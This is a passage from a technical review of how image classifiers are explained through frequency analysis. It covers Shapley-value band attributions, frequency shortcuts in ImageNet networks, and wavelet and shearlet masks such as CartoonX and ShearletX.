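
v(S) = average of log Q(y | x filtered to S) − average of log Q(y | x with no bands)

Here Q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y, and the averages are over the images. Suppose Q is 0.001 for an empty image, 0.1 with the low bands and 0.5 with all bands. With natural logarithms, the low bands get a credit of 4.6 and the remaining bands get only 1.6, although the remaining bands raise the probability by four times as much. Using the logarithm therefore gives a band more credit for making the correct class plausible than for making it nearly certain.

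Luo and colleagues chose the logarithm for its link to information theory. They prove that, up to a constant, v(S) equals the information the filtered images contain about their labels minus a penalty for the gap between the classifier's probabilities and the true probabilities. A high value therefore means the classifier makes good use of the information in those bands.

The Shapley value of band i is

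ψᵢ = Σ (1/M) · [1 / C(M − 1, |S|)] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all combinations S without band i, |S| is the number of bands in S, and C(M − 1, |S|) is the number of combinations of that size. With eight bands, this compares 128 pairs of combinations for each band. Combinations of each size get a total weight of 1/8, so adding a band to an empty image counts as much as adding it to all the others.

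To compare networks, Luo and colleagues normalise the eight values. They subtract the smallest value from all of them and divide by the new sum. The result is the spectral importance distribution, a profile whose entries add up to 1. A weighted sum then condenses the profile into a single robustness score. The weight is 1 for the lowest band and shrinks by a factor of 0.75 with each band, to 0.13 for the highest. With eight bands, the score works out as

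score = |Σ 0.75ᵏ · pₖ − 0.45| ÷ 1.05

where pₖ is the profile's entry for band k and 0.45 is what a uniform profile would give.

The experiments use eight bands and 200 images, which takes 51,200 runs of the network, far fewer than a Fourier heat map for ImageNet.

### Results on robustness

Luo and colleagues compared the score with several measures of robustness in networks pretrained on ImageNet. Among five networks, higher scores were associated with lower error on ImageNet-C, a standard collection of corrupted photographs. Among eight networks, higher scores were associated with smaller changes in the predicted probabilities when the images contained white noise, blur or adversarial perturbations. This association held for two kinds of attack and at different strengths. However, the groups are small, and the networks differ in many ways besides their use of frequencies.

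Luo and colleagues compared 18 architectures, including three transformers (ViT, Swin and MaxViT). The transformers had similar profiles, and Luo and colleagues conclude that vision transformers use robust features more than convolutional networks do. One convolutional network, EfficientNet v2, had a profile close to theirs. The number of parameters did not explain the differences between networks. Because all the networks were already trained, the comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training recipe.

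This doesn't contradict Krishnamachari and colleagues, who found a vision transformer more sensitive to middle and high frequencies, because sensitivity and contribution can differ.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how wrong labels in the training data affect the profiles. They gave random labels to between 20% and 100% of the images in Caltech101, a set of object photographs, and trained GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and MobileNet v2 on each version and on the clean data. As the share of random labels grew, the profiles became more uniform in all three networks. Luo and colleagues take this to mean that label noise makes networks use more non-robust features.

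A simpler explanation may be that the low bands lost value without the high bands gaining any, because a network trained on mostly random labels learns little that helps it recognise objects. The profile contains only relative shares, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Untrained networks also had roughly uniform profiles.

### Weaknesses of the score

Luo and colleagues chose the constant 0.75 because it gave the best correlation with robustness. Some of the agreement therefore comes from that choice, which makes the correlations weaker evidence than they appear. A stricter test would be to choose the constant using one group of networks and measure the correlation on another.

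The normalisation also discards information because subtracting the smallest value always leaves one band at zero, however much it contributed. In the two-band example, shares of 2.75 and 1.25 become 1 and 0, so the high band gets no credit although it contributed almost a third of the score. The normalised profile also can't be uniform, yet the score uses a uniform profile as its reference for a network without preferences.

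Another problem is that the absolute value in the formula makes the score measure distance from a uniform profile in either direction. A network that relied only on the lowest band would score 0.52, and one that relied only on the highest would score 0.30. The second score is within the range of the ImageNet networks in the charts, although by the method's own assumption that network should be the least robust of all. Distinguishing it from the ImageNet networks requires the full profile, not just the score.

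Each added band doubles the number of combinations, so finer profiles quickly require much more computation. Sixteen bands would require 65,536 filtered copies of every image, and the 25 bins used by de Mijolla and colleagues more than 33 million. They sampled combinations at random instead. Luo and colleagues consider eight bands enough for studying robustness.

Eight bands can still hide important differences. In the networks that Shao and colleagues studied, the more robust ones had more of their adversarial perturbation energy below 3.5 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.87) but less between 7 and 14 (−0.67). For a 224-pixel image, eight equal bands would put both ranges in the lowest band. These figures measure sensitivity, not contribution, but they give a reason to doubt that features simply become less robust as frequency rises.

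Low-frequency attacks are a more direct exception. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that carefully built low-frequency perturbations can fool a network, sometimes without a person noticing. A network can therefore score high for relying on low frequencies and still be vulnerable to attacks on them.

### Credit for small patches of the spectrum

A possible reason such attacks succeed comes from an earlier study that divided the spectrum much more finely. In *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Ren and Yan (2022) computed a separate set of Shapley values for every image. They describe their work as the first to use Shapley values in the frequency domain, although de Mijolla and colleagues had done so two years earlier. For CIFAR-10 they divided the spectrum into 256 patches, too many to try every combination, so they estimated the values from random orderings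 of the patches.

One method defines the value of a combination of patches as the network's output for the correct class minus its output when only the image's average brightness remains. A patch gets a negative Shapley value if it tends to lower the output for the correct class. I-ASIDE can also produce negative values, but its normalisation removes the sign.

The values varied a lot between images. For an ImageNet photograph of a goldfish, the helpful components were mostly low frequencies that showed the body of the fish, while the contour and other textures counted against the correct class. For a photograph of a shark, the contour helped. An average over the dataset would describe neither image well.

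On average, low frequencies made large positive contributions in a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 images, while high frequencies contributed almost nothing. On adversarial images, the high frequencies made strongly negative contributions. With adversarial training, high frequencies contributed close to nothing on both kinds of image. High-frequency detail therefore did little for the ordinary network's correct predictions, but an attacker could use it to cause errors.

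Chen and colleagues also compared the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using absolute values so that positive and negative contributions would not cancel out. The more high frequencies mattered for a class in the ordinary network, the less accurate an adversarially trained network was on attacked images of that class (correlation −0.88). Birds, cats, deer and dogs were among the vulnerable classes, and cars, ships and trucks were among the robust ones. The correlation is based on only ten classes, and animals differ from vehicles in more than fine detail.

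Every frequency contained both helpful and harmful components, and both were more common at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker restricted to low frequencies can still weaken the helpful components and strengthen the harmful ones. They counted a component as significant if its value was more than 20% of the largest value at the same frequency, so the count is evidence that both kinds are widespread but doesn't measure how much they matter.

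They also used the values to improve adversarial training, by collecting the harmful components from a small share of the training images and adding them to other images of the same class. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, rose from 44.1% to 46.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 84.5% to 82.9%. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, accuracy under attack rose from 47.7% to 49.2% with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Suppressing all high frequencies instead lowered accuracy under attack to 45.1%.

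This is some evidence that detailed credit is more useful than simply treating low frequencies as good and high frequencies as bad. But Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with adding randomly chosen components, which might also have helped.

Their study also has a theoretical limit. They point out that for a product such as f = x₁x₂x₃, with absent inputs set to zero, Shapley values give each input a third of the credit whatever its value. They defend the method by arguing that a convolution is linear in the frequencies, so a convolutional network is approximately linear too. But if the network were exactly linear, removing one frequency at a time would give the same answer, and Shapley values would be unnecessary.

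### Newer work

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, a doctoral thesis, reprints the I-ASIDE study largely unchanged and adds a theory of sensitivity. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a small change in its input. The thesis splits a bound on this constant into contributions from different frequencies ζ:

K(ζ) = 2π · ‖ζ‖ · |f̂(ζ)|

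where f̂ is the Fourier transform of the network's function. The factor ‖ζ‖ gives high frequencies more weight. These frequencies describe how rapidly the output oscillates as the input changes, though, and not how rapidly brightness alternates across an image. A network that just adds up fine light-dark differences responds to high spatial frequencies, but its output does not oscillate at all. The formula therefore doesn't explain the I-ASIDE profiles on its own.

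Luo's thesis gives more direct evidence from a small convolutional network trained separately on ten versions of CIFAR-10, each with a different upper limit on spatial frequency. Networks trained on images with more fine detail had larger Lipschitz constants, which suggests that learning from fine detail makes a network more sensitive to small changes in its input.

Other recent work divides credit among the frequencies of signals that are not images. *CS-SHAP* (2025) does this for networks that diagnose machine faults. *FreqLens* (2026) avoids the problem of combinations by changing the model. Its time-series forecaster has a separate small network for each selected frequency and adds up their outputs, so each frequency's contribution is exactly its Shapley value. But this means frequencies can't have joint effects. In the two-band example, such a model would return 2.5 for the full image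 instead of 4. Another part of the forecaster handles patterns that don't repeat, and its output isn't credited to any frequency.

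## Do classifiers recognise some classes by a few frequencies?

A network may recognise a particular class, such as zebras, by a small set of frequencies scattered over the spectrum, which a profile of eight broad bands can't show. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues looked for such sets, which they call frequency shortcuts. The network uses a shortcut in place of the object's wider appearance. The group's earlier workshop paper, *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2022), found that these sets often correspond to textures, and the 2023 study also found some that correspond to shapes.

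### What networks learn first

Wang and colleagues began with artificial images, where they could decide what separated the classes. They built four datasets of 32 by 32 pixel images by adding up randomly chosen waves. They split the spectrum into four equal bands and made a different band distinctive in each dataset, from the lowest to the highest. Every dataset has four classes:

| Class | Frequencies in its images |
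|---|---|
| C0 | All bands except the distinctive one, plus a special pattern |
| C1 | All bands except the distinctive one |
| C2 | All four bands |
| C3 | Only the distinctive band |

The special pattern consists of eight fixed frequencies that the other classes never contain.

In the first few training steps, a ResNet18 generally recognised C3 best, followed by C0. This happened in all four datasets, even the one where C3 contained only the highest frequencies. AlexNet, VGG16 and a smaller ResNet also learned C3 first. What a network learns first therefore depends on which frequencies, low or high, best separate the classes.

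This doesn't contradict the well-known finding that networks learn low frequencies first. As He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, point out, that finding concerns the frequencies of the network's function, the kind that Luo's thesis analyses, and not those of the image. For spatial frequencies, they use a result by Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis on convolutional networks without nonlinear steps:

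growth rate of kⱼ = c · kⱼ · φⱼ · (s − a)

Here kⱼ is the strength of a filter at frequency j, and φⱼ is the amount of that frequency in one of the main patterns of the class-average images. The difference s − a is how much of the pattern the network still has to learn, and c is a constant. The filter grows fastest at the frequencies that are strongest in the pattern. In photographs these are usually low frequencies, but the equation does not require them to be low.

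In another test, Wang and colleagues removed two of the four bands from the artificial images. In the datasets whose distinctive band was the lowest or the highest, recognition of C2 changed by only about one percentage point, which they take as evidence of a shortcut. However, the distinctive band plus any other band is enough to identify C2, because C0 and C1 lack the distinctive band and C3 contains only that band. The networks may therefore have learned what defines the class rather than a shortcut.

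The remaining experiments use ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues compared the average spectrum of each class with those of the other nine. Zebra photographs had unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird photographs had less energy than the other classes across almost the whole spectrum. Networks learned both classes early, although Wang and colleagues caution against using the comparison to predict which class a network will learn first.

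### Dominant frequency maps

The method for finding shortcuts removes frequencies and measures how much performance drops. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already done this for single frequencies and for rings of neighbouring frequencies, each ring containing an equal share of the images' energy. The effect on accuracy varied far more between datasets than between architectures. On small images (CIFAR-10 and SVHN), removing rings near the middle of the frequency range reduced accuracy most. On larger photographs of animals and faces, lower frequencies tended to matter more. Abello and colleagues suggest that which frequencies a network relies on depends more on the data than on the network.

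Wang and colleagues turned removal into a test for individual classes:

1. Remove one frequency from the images of a class and record how much the network's loss rises.
2. Do the same for every other frequency and rank them all by the rise in loss.
3. Keep the top 5%. The chart of these frequencies is the class's dominant frequency map.
4. Filter the test images of all ten classes so that only these frequencies remain.
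5. Run the network on the filtered images. The true positive rate is the share of the class's own images that the network still recognises. The false positive rate is the share of other images that it wrongly assigns to the class.

If both rates are high, Wang and colleagues conclude that the network has learned a shortcut, because the chosen frequencies are enough to identify the class and also lead the network to mistake images of other things for it.

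ResNet18 recognised 80% of the zebras from 5% of the frequencies, and it labelled 11.8% of the other images as zebras. For container ships, the rates were 54% and 18.9% with ResNet18, and 70% and 42% with VGG16. Most classes fared much worse after filtering. For example, ResNet18 recognised 2% of the oxen and none of the wagons.

ResNet50, a larger network, recognised only 16% of the zebras from its zebra map. But it recognised 70% of container ships and 54% of airliners from their maps, with false positive rates above 20%, so more capacity did not eliminate shortcuts.

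Data augmentation (altering training images to add variety) had mixed effects. With AutoAugment, ResNet18's true positive rate fell to 26% for zebras and 18% for container ships. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, reduced the rate to 16% for zebras but raised it to 88% for container ships. After training on stylised images, which keep an object's shape but replace its textures, the network recognised 98% of the Siamese cats from 5% of the frequencies, but it also labelled 54.7% of the other images as Siamese cats.

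Some of the improvement may only mean that the network needed a few more frequencies. When the images kept the top 10% of frequencies, the true positive rate for zebras rose to 64% with AutoAugment and 68% with AugMix.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts transfer between architectures. They filtered images with the maps of the ResNet18 trained on stylised images, then gave them to ViT-B, a vision transformer. ViT-B recognised 82% of the Siamese cats and 92% of the container ships, with false positive rates of 22% and 25%. They conclude that ViT-B can exploit shortcuts that another network has learned.

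The Siamese cat result fits this conclusion, but the container ship result doesn't. The ResNet18 that supplied the map recognised only 6% of container ships from those frequencies, so it had no shortcut in them that could transfer to ViT-B. ViT-B may be more robust to filtering, or it may tend to label filtered images as container ships.

### A shortcut or a default label?

A classifier must give every image one of its labels, even a photograph with 95% of its frequencies missing, which is unlike anything in its training data. Some networks might assign most heavily filtered images to a single class, whatever they show. This default class would have high true positive and false positive rates, the same pattern that Wang and colleagues look for.

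If a network ignored the content of the filtered images, the two rates would be equal. For zebras, they differ widely (80% and 11.8%), so the remaining frequencies help ResNet18 distinguish zebras from other classes. The gap is much smaller for VGG16 on container ships. The rates for Siamese cats after training on stylised images imply that the network gave this label to 59% of all filtered test images, although only 10% showed Siamese cats.

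The results also depend on how many frequencies the map keeps. Each cell in this table gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate:

| Network and class | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, zebra | 38%, 8% | 80%, 12% | 90%, 12% |
| ResNet18, container ship | 40%, 15% | 54%, 19% | 84%, 23% |
| ResNet18 with AugMix, container ship | 94%, 64% | 88%, 24% | 90%, 20% |
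| VGG16, container ship | 6%, 6% | 70%, 42% | 82%, 14% |
| VGG16, ox | 76%, 36% | 22%, 15% | 10%, 11% |
| ResNet18 with stylised images, ox | 74%, 40% | 6%, 5% | 94%, 39% |

For zebras, recognition improves as more frequencies are added and false positives barely change, as expected if the map contained real evidence. But VGG16 recognised most oxen from 1% of the frequencies and hardly any from 10%. VGG16 may tend to label very heavily filtered images as oxen, which is at least as likely as the extra frequencies interfering with a genuine cue. With stylised training, the rate for oxen drops and then rises again, so a test at 5% alone would miss a shortcut that seems to appear at the other two cut-offs.

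Two controls would help separate these explanations. The first is to filter zebra photographs with random sets of frequencies that match the zebra map in number and typical energy. If the network still recognised the zebras, the particular frequencies in the map would not matter much. The second is to filter photographs of every class with the maps of other classes. If zebra were a default class, the network would label images as zebra under many different maps, while a real zebra shortcut should work mainly with the zebra map.

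Wang and colleagues do not report these controls in their 2023 or later work, and neither do He and colleagues. Some of the evidence would take little extra work to collect. For example, ResNet18 mislabelled all 50 filtered wagon images, and a list of the labels it gave would show whether it assigned most of them to one class.

Even a good result on both controls would show only that the frequencies are sufficient, not that the network ignores the rest of the animal when it is visible. Wang and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that one network does ignore it, but only from a single case. The network confidently classified a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra, and blending that picture with a photograph of a horse increased its confidence in "zebra".

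### Shortcuts in unfamiliar images

A network can score well without having learned much about the objects if the test set contains the same shortcut as the training data. To check whether networks only appear to generalise, Wang and colleagues collected 700 pictures in seven styles, including cartoons, sketches, sculptures and toys. The ten classes correspond to those of ImageNet-10 but are not identical. Horses replace zebras because they have a similar shape but no stripes. Fishing vessels replace container ships, and tabby cats replace Siamese cats.

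ResNet18 matched only 3% of the horses with "zebra", compared with an average of 37% over the ten classes. It matched 43% of the fishing vessels with "container ship". Wang and colleagues explain that the zebra shortcut was missing from the horses, while the container ship shortcut was still present in the fishing vessels.

The comparison between networks gives this explanation less support. The network with AutoAugment had a much weaker zebra shortcut, but it matched none of the horses. The network with stylised training did best on fishing vessels, at 64%, although it showed no container ship shortcut at the 5% cut-off. Tabby cats did better than average only with stylised training, and then by less than one percentage point. "Zebra" is also debatable as the right answer for a horse, since stripes are a sensible way to tell the two apart.

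### Searching for frequencies that work together

Ranking frequencies one at a time puts redundant cues, such as a cat's whiskers and pointed ears, near the bottom, so the map leaves them out. Shapley values would take far too much computation for thousands of separate frequencies.

For a weak wave, the ranking is also close to an ordinary gradient method, because removing a small amount zₖ of wave k changes the loss by about −zₖ · ∂L/∂zₖ, which is gradient times input with the sign reversed. The ranking therefore describes how the loss changes near the original photograph, while the filtering test uses an image with nearly everything removed.

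The same group later replaced the ranking with a search over combinations. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, divide the spectrum into large blocks and build many random sets, each with 60% of the blocks. They filter images with every set and, for each class, keep the sets that give the lowest loss. The next round samples smaller blocks from the best sets. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain. Searching all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes about 220 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 8,500 for the older method.

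On ImageNet-10, the search found sets that worked much better for a ResNet18. The true positive rate rose from 2% to 90% for oxen, from 8% to 88% for airliners and from 14% to 78% for frogs, though it fell from 80% to 70% for zebras. The average over the ten classes rose from 29% to 63%. This is strong evidence that ranking frequencies individually misses sets of frequencies that are sufficient together.

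But the search makes the default-label problem worse because it measures the loss for a class only on images of that class. A set of frequencies that made the network label everything as an ox would get an excellent score for oxen. The 2025 study also judges shortcuts by the true positive rate alone. Under its 60% threshold, the older ResNet18 results show shortcuts for zebras and Siamese cats, whereas the 2023 study named zebras and container ships. Siamese cats had a true positive rate of 80% but a false positive rate of only 3.6%.

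Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 found different frequencies that produced similar-looking patterns. A map from this search therefore shows one of several sufficient sets of frequencies, and its exact frequencies are not a reliable list of what the network uses.

The number of classes with shortcuts in ImageNet depends greatly on the definition:

| Network | Over 50% recognised, 5% of frequencies | Over 90% recognised, 5% of frequencies | Over 50% recognised, 22% of frequencies |
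|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 22 | 1 | 642 |
| ResNet50 | 33 | 1 | 782 |
| ViT-B | 54 | 1 | 820 |
| CCT | 142 | 3 | 890 |

CCT is a compact transformer with some convolutional layers. The last column is weak evidence of shortcuts, because photographs with 22% of their frequencies look almost normal. Very strong shortcuts are rare. The only class that ResNet18 recognised in more than 90% of the filtered photographs was "window screen", at 94%, compared with 66% of the originals. A picture made of a few waves can look like a mesh, so the filtering may have made the images look more like window screens.

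The networks recognised classes with shortcuts better than other classes in ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs and images with a simple adversarial perturbation, but worse in ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, paintings and other renditions. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts can help when new images preserve them and hurt otherwise. Although CCT had the most shortcuts of the four networks, it was more accurate than ResNet50 on corrupted images (58% against 49%) and about equally accurate on clean ones.

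The good results on damaged images may have a simpler explanation. Filtering also damages images, so the test selects classes that the network can recognise in damaged images. The network should therefore also recognise those classes well despite noise and blur. The poor results on ImageNet-R are more informative, because tolerance of damage would not predict them.

### Training networks to avoid shortcuts

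Making a shortcut's frequencies less specific to one class can discourage a network from using it. *DFM-X* (Wang, Brune and colleagues, 2023) filters some of the training images with the dominant frequency map of a different class, so the network has to recognise a truck, for example, from the frequencies that matter for birds. Filtering half of the training images this way raised a ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77.5% to 81.4% and left its accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. On the corrupted images, AugMix alone achieved 83.5%, and the two methods combined achieved 84.6%.

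This training uses other classes' maps, but it isn't the control the shortcut test needs. It also has no comparison with random maps, so the benefit could come from training on filtered images in general.

During training, He and colleagues alter the strength of the images' low frequencies in the direction that most increases the loss, and delete the frequencies to which the network is currently most sensitive. With both techniques, the true positive rate on filtered images, averaged over the ten ImageNet-10 classes, fell from 28.6% to 21.2%, and the false positive rate from 4.1% to 3.0%. Using either technique alone raised the false positive rate.

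These averages can hide a strong shortcut. Training on stylised images produces the 98% result for Siamese cats, yet its average true positive rate is 25%, compared with 28.6% for ordinary training. A lower average could also mean that the network is less robust to filtering. The reliability of the measure still needs study, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar filtered images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed low frequencies from the training and test images and trained a new network for each amount of removal. They studied tasks where fine patterns matter more than an object's outline, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that works with real numbers.

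A ResNet-50 trained on the complete images depended heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies. Training a new network on images without those frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10%, and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog, but by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10. The low frequencies had evidently kept the networks from making full use of finer detail. Filtering images only at test time could not have shown this. Part of the benefit may come from removing uneven lighting, which could make the task easier to learn.

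This evidence concerns frequencies that a network uses across all classes, so it doesn't show that a single class has its own shortcut. The zebra result could be tested in a similar way, by removing the frequencies in the zebra map from every training and test image and checking whether a new network learns to recognise zebras without them.

Şirin and colleagues also tested large pretrained models, but trained only a final layer on top of them. On the ground images, removing low frequencies improved DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5% but sharply reduced CLIP's. They conclude that CLIP is heavily biased towards low frequencies. But CLIP itself had not been retrained, so some of the fall could be because the filtered images differed from its training data.

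## How do wavelet and shearlet masks explain one prediction?

A map of the frequencies that identify zebras describes how a network treats the whole class, and the waves in it have no location in any particular photograph. To explain a single prediction, Kolek and colleagues developed CartoonX, which searches for a small set of wavelet coefficients that is enough to keep the classifier's answer. It turns these coefficients back into a picture that keeps only some of the photograph's detail and leaves much of the rest blurred or black. Two later methods, WaveletX and ShearletX, remove more of the blur, and ShearletX also produces sharper edges.

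### Keeping a few features and randomising the rest

CartoonX builds on a definition of relevance that Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) proposed in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*. A set of features is relevant to a prediction if the classifier's score stays nearly constant when all the other features take random values. Let S be the set of features to keep, and let y be a copy of the image x that has the original values in S and random values everywhere else. The expected distortion of S is

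D(S) = average of ½ · (f(x) − f(y))²

where f is the classifier's score for the class and the average runs over the random values. A rate-distortion explanation is the smallest set whose distortion stays below a chosen limit. The name comes from the theory of lossy compression, which studies how few numbers can describe a signal with a given error. In this case the error is in the classifier's output, so an explanation can discard anything that doesn't affect the prediction, however obvious it is to a person.

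In the four-pixel example, keeping one Fourier frequency or two Haar coefficients preserves the output when noise replaces the rest, while a pixel explanation has to keep all four pixels. If the random values have the same mean (5) and standard deviation (1) as the pixels, randomising one pixel gives a distortion of 1, randomising two gives 3, randomising three gives 6 and randomising all four gives 10.

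Finding the smallest set is extremely hard in general. Macdonald and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. For comparison, keeping every feature gives a set within a factor of d. The proof concerns worst-case networks, and trained networks may be easier, but no practical method is guaranteed to find a set close to the smallest.

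Practical methods therefore solve an easier version of the problem. They replace the yes-or-no choice with a mask m, which gives each feature a value between 0 and 1. A feature with a mask value of 1 keeps its original value, one with 0 becomes random noise v, and values in between mix the two:

minimise D(m) + λ · ‖m‖₁, with y = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ v

The symbol ⊙ is multiplication entry by entry, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, and λ is the penalty for keeping a feature. If the classifier is differentiable, gradient descent can improve the mask step by step.

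Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* that the method looks for a set of features that work together, so a mask value isn't a share of the prediction, and the values don't add up to the output as Shapley values do. They also note that the problem may have more than one solution. For a cat with visible whiskers and pointed ears, one run might keep the whiskers and another the ears.

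### How CartoonX works

CartoonX applies this objective to wavelet coefficients. Kolek and colleagues chose them because photographs consist largely of smooth areas separated by edges, and a few wavelet coefficients can describe such an image fairly well. A small set of pixels, by contrast, looks like scattered dots. The algorithm has seven steps:

1. Compute the wavelet coefficients z of the image, over five scales.
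2. Give every coefficient a mask value of 1. The three colour channels share one mask.
3. Draw 64 sets of random coefficients. At each scale, the noise has the same mean and standard deviation as the image's own coefficients.
4. Mix the original and random coefficients according to the mask, turn each mixture back into an image, and clip its pixel values to the allowed range.
5. Run the classifier on the 64 images, average the distortion, and add the price of the mask.
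6. Change the mask slightly in the direction that lowers this total, keep its values between 0 and 1, and return to step 3. The experiments use 2,000 rounds.
7. Multiply the final mask by the wavelet coefficients of a greyscale version of the photograph and transform the result back into a picture.

Matching the noise to each scale matters because a photograph's coarse coefficients are usually much larger than its fine ones. Noise of equal strength at every scale would swamp the fine detail if it were strong enough to hide the coarse shapes. Replacing coefficients with zeros instead of noise gave much less meaningful explanations. Kolek and colleagues also tried four measures of distortion, including the squared change in the predicted class's probability, and saw no significant difference in the resulting pictures.

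Kolek and colleagues penalize the mask heavily, setting λ so that keeping every coefficient adds between 20 and 80 to the loss. A mask of all zeros has no penalty, and its distortion can't exceed 1 if the measure is the squared change in probability. The best mask's total loss therefore can't exceed 1 either, so its average value must be at most 5% at the lowest λ and 1.25% at the highest.

This also means that the objective does not guarantee that the mask preserves the prediction. If preserving it would take too many coefficients, the best mask may let the probability fall. One has to check how much of the probability remains before treating a CartoonX picture as sufficient evidence for the prediction.

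### Blur is cheap and detail is expensive

The penalty on a mask depends on the number of coefficients it keeps, not on the area they cover. Take a 256 by 256 image and, for simple arithmetic, the Haar wavelet with five scales. Each approximation coefficient gives the average brightness of a 32 by 32 pixel block, so 16 of them cover a quarter of the image. A straight edge 128 pixels long can require 64 coefficients at the finest scale and 32, 16, 8 and 4 at the coarser ones, for a total of 124. Keeping a large blurred area can therefore add much less to the penalty than keeping one sharp edge.

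Detail is therefore the most informative part of a CartoonX picture. A sharp edge should survive only if replacing it with noise would harm the prediction by more than the penalty for keeping it. In an example from Kolek and colleagues, the player and the basket in a photograph of a basketball game stay sharp while the crowd blurs, so the classifier can predict "basketball" without a clear view of the crowd. In another, a sports car stays sharp while an SUV and some dogs blur.

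Blurred areas are harder to interpret. The blur might remain because the area's brightness matters, or because a coarse coefficient that matters in one corner of a block also brightens the rest of it. Black areas have lost even their coarse brightness, unless they were dark in the original. Hege and colleagues advise readers to treat both blurred and black regions as irrelevant. This is reasonable for the detail in those regions, but their brightness can still matter.

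The picture also fails to show some of the coefficients that the mask keeps. A clear sky has fine coefficients close to zero, and keeping them protects the sky from noise. If the classifier needs a clean sky to recognise an aeroplane, these coefficients belong in the explanation. But they are not visible in the picture, because multiplying them by any mask value still gives nearly zero.

The final picture also differs from the images tested during the search. In the search, the classifier receives colour images with noise in place of the missing coefficients, while the picture shown to the reader is greyscale and has zeros in their place. Kolek and colleagues describe this picture as enough to retain the classification, but the search never tests it. The greyscale picture also can't show whether the prediction depended on colour.

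### Reading a misclassified photograph

The most striking CartoonX pictures explain mistakes. Kolek and colleagues discuss three by MobileNetV3-Small, a compact convolutional network:

- A man holds a dog, and the network answers "diaper". In the CartoonX picture, he seems to be holding a baby. Kolek and colleagues suggest that the network may associate diapers with babies, and babies with the man's pose.
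- A dog sits on a chair with a leopard pattern, and the network answers "Egyptian cat". The picture joins the dog's head to parts of the armchair, which look like a cat's body and legs.
- A man in a striped sweater stands with his back to the camera, and the network answers "screw". The stripes remain, and they resemble the thread of a screw.

The search tests whether the remaining coefficients are enough to produce the wrong label, but not whether they represent a baby, a cat's body or a screw thread to the network. Viewers supply those descriptions after reading the label. A vague shape in a man's arms can look like many things, but the label "diaper" makes a baby the obvious interpretation.

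The screw example requires the least interpretation because the stripes are in the photograph, and an editor could remove or rotate them to see whether the answer changes. The explanation involving a baby requires more, because there is no baby in the photograph and the picture can't show the association between babies and diapers that the explanation depends on. Kolek and colleagues rightly call this link only a possibility. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, makes the stronger claim that such pictures give insight into what the network "saw".

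Two controls would show how much of the interpretation comes from the viewer. One is to hide the label and ask people what the man is holding. The other is to compress the image, keeping only as many wavelet coefficients as CartoonX does. As Kolek and colleagues point out, compression keeps the largest coefficients, while CartoonX keeps those that matter to the classifier. If the compressed image also appeared to show a baby, the baby would come from the loss of detail and would not be evidence about the network.

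An independent study, *[Re] On the Reproducibility of CartoonX*, repeated the experiments, added a vision transformer and largely confirmed the original claims. It judged most of the explanations valuable. This is good evidence that the method works as described on more than one kind of network, but it doesn't show whether people interpret the pictures correctly.

### WaveletX and ShearletX

The group that developed CartoonX later wrote in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) that the method's blurry areas can be hard to interpret and that it has no clear advantage over smooth pixel masks, which the original paper had not compared it with. They proposed penalizing everything that remains visible and using shearlets instead of wavelets.

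WaveletX makes only the first change. ShearletX makes both, and its objective is

maximise: average of p(T⁻¹(m ⊙ z + (1 − m) ⊙ v)) − λ₁ · ‖m‖₁ − λ₂ · ‖T⁻¹(m ⊙ z)‖₁

Here T is the shearlet transform, z contains the image's shearlet coefficients, v is noise and p is the probability of the predicted class. The first term favors a high probability when noise replaces the removed coefficients, and the second penalizes every coefficient kept. The last term, the spatial penalty, transforms the kept coefficients back into an image and penalizes the total magnitude of its pixel values. WaveletX has the same objective, with the wavelet transform as T.

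The spatial penalty discourages blur. Under the old objective, one coarse coefficient could light up a block of 1,024 pixels and be penalized no more than a coefficient for a single fine detail. The new objective also penalizes the brightness of the whole block. Smooth areas should therefore remain only if the classification depends on them, so they too become evidence, such as the brown head of an English foxhound or the green of a frog. ShearletX pictures are in colour, but colours that don't affect the classification can come out distorted.

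Black pixels add nothing to the penalty if black has the value zero, as it does in CartoonX, so the penalty affects bright and dark objects differently. A dog's black coat might matter a great deal to a classifier and still look the same as an area that the mask removed.

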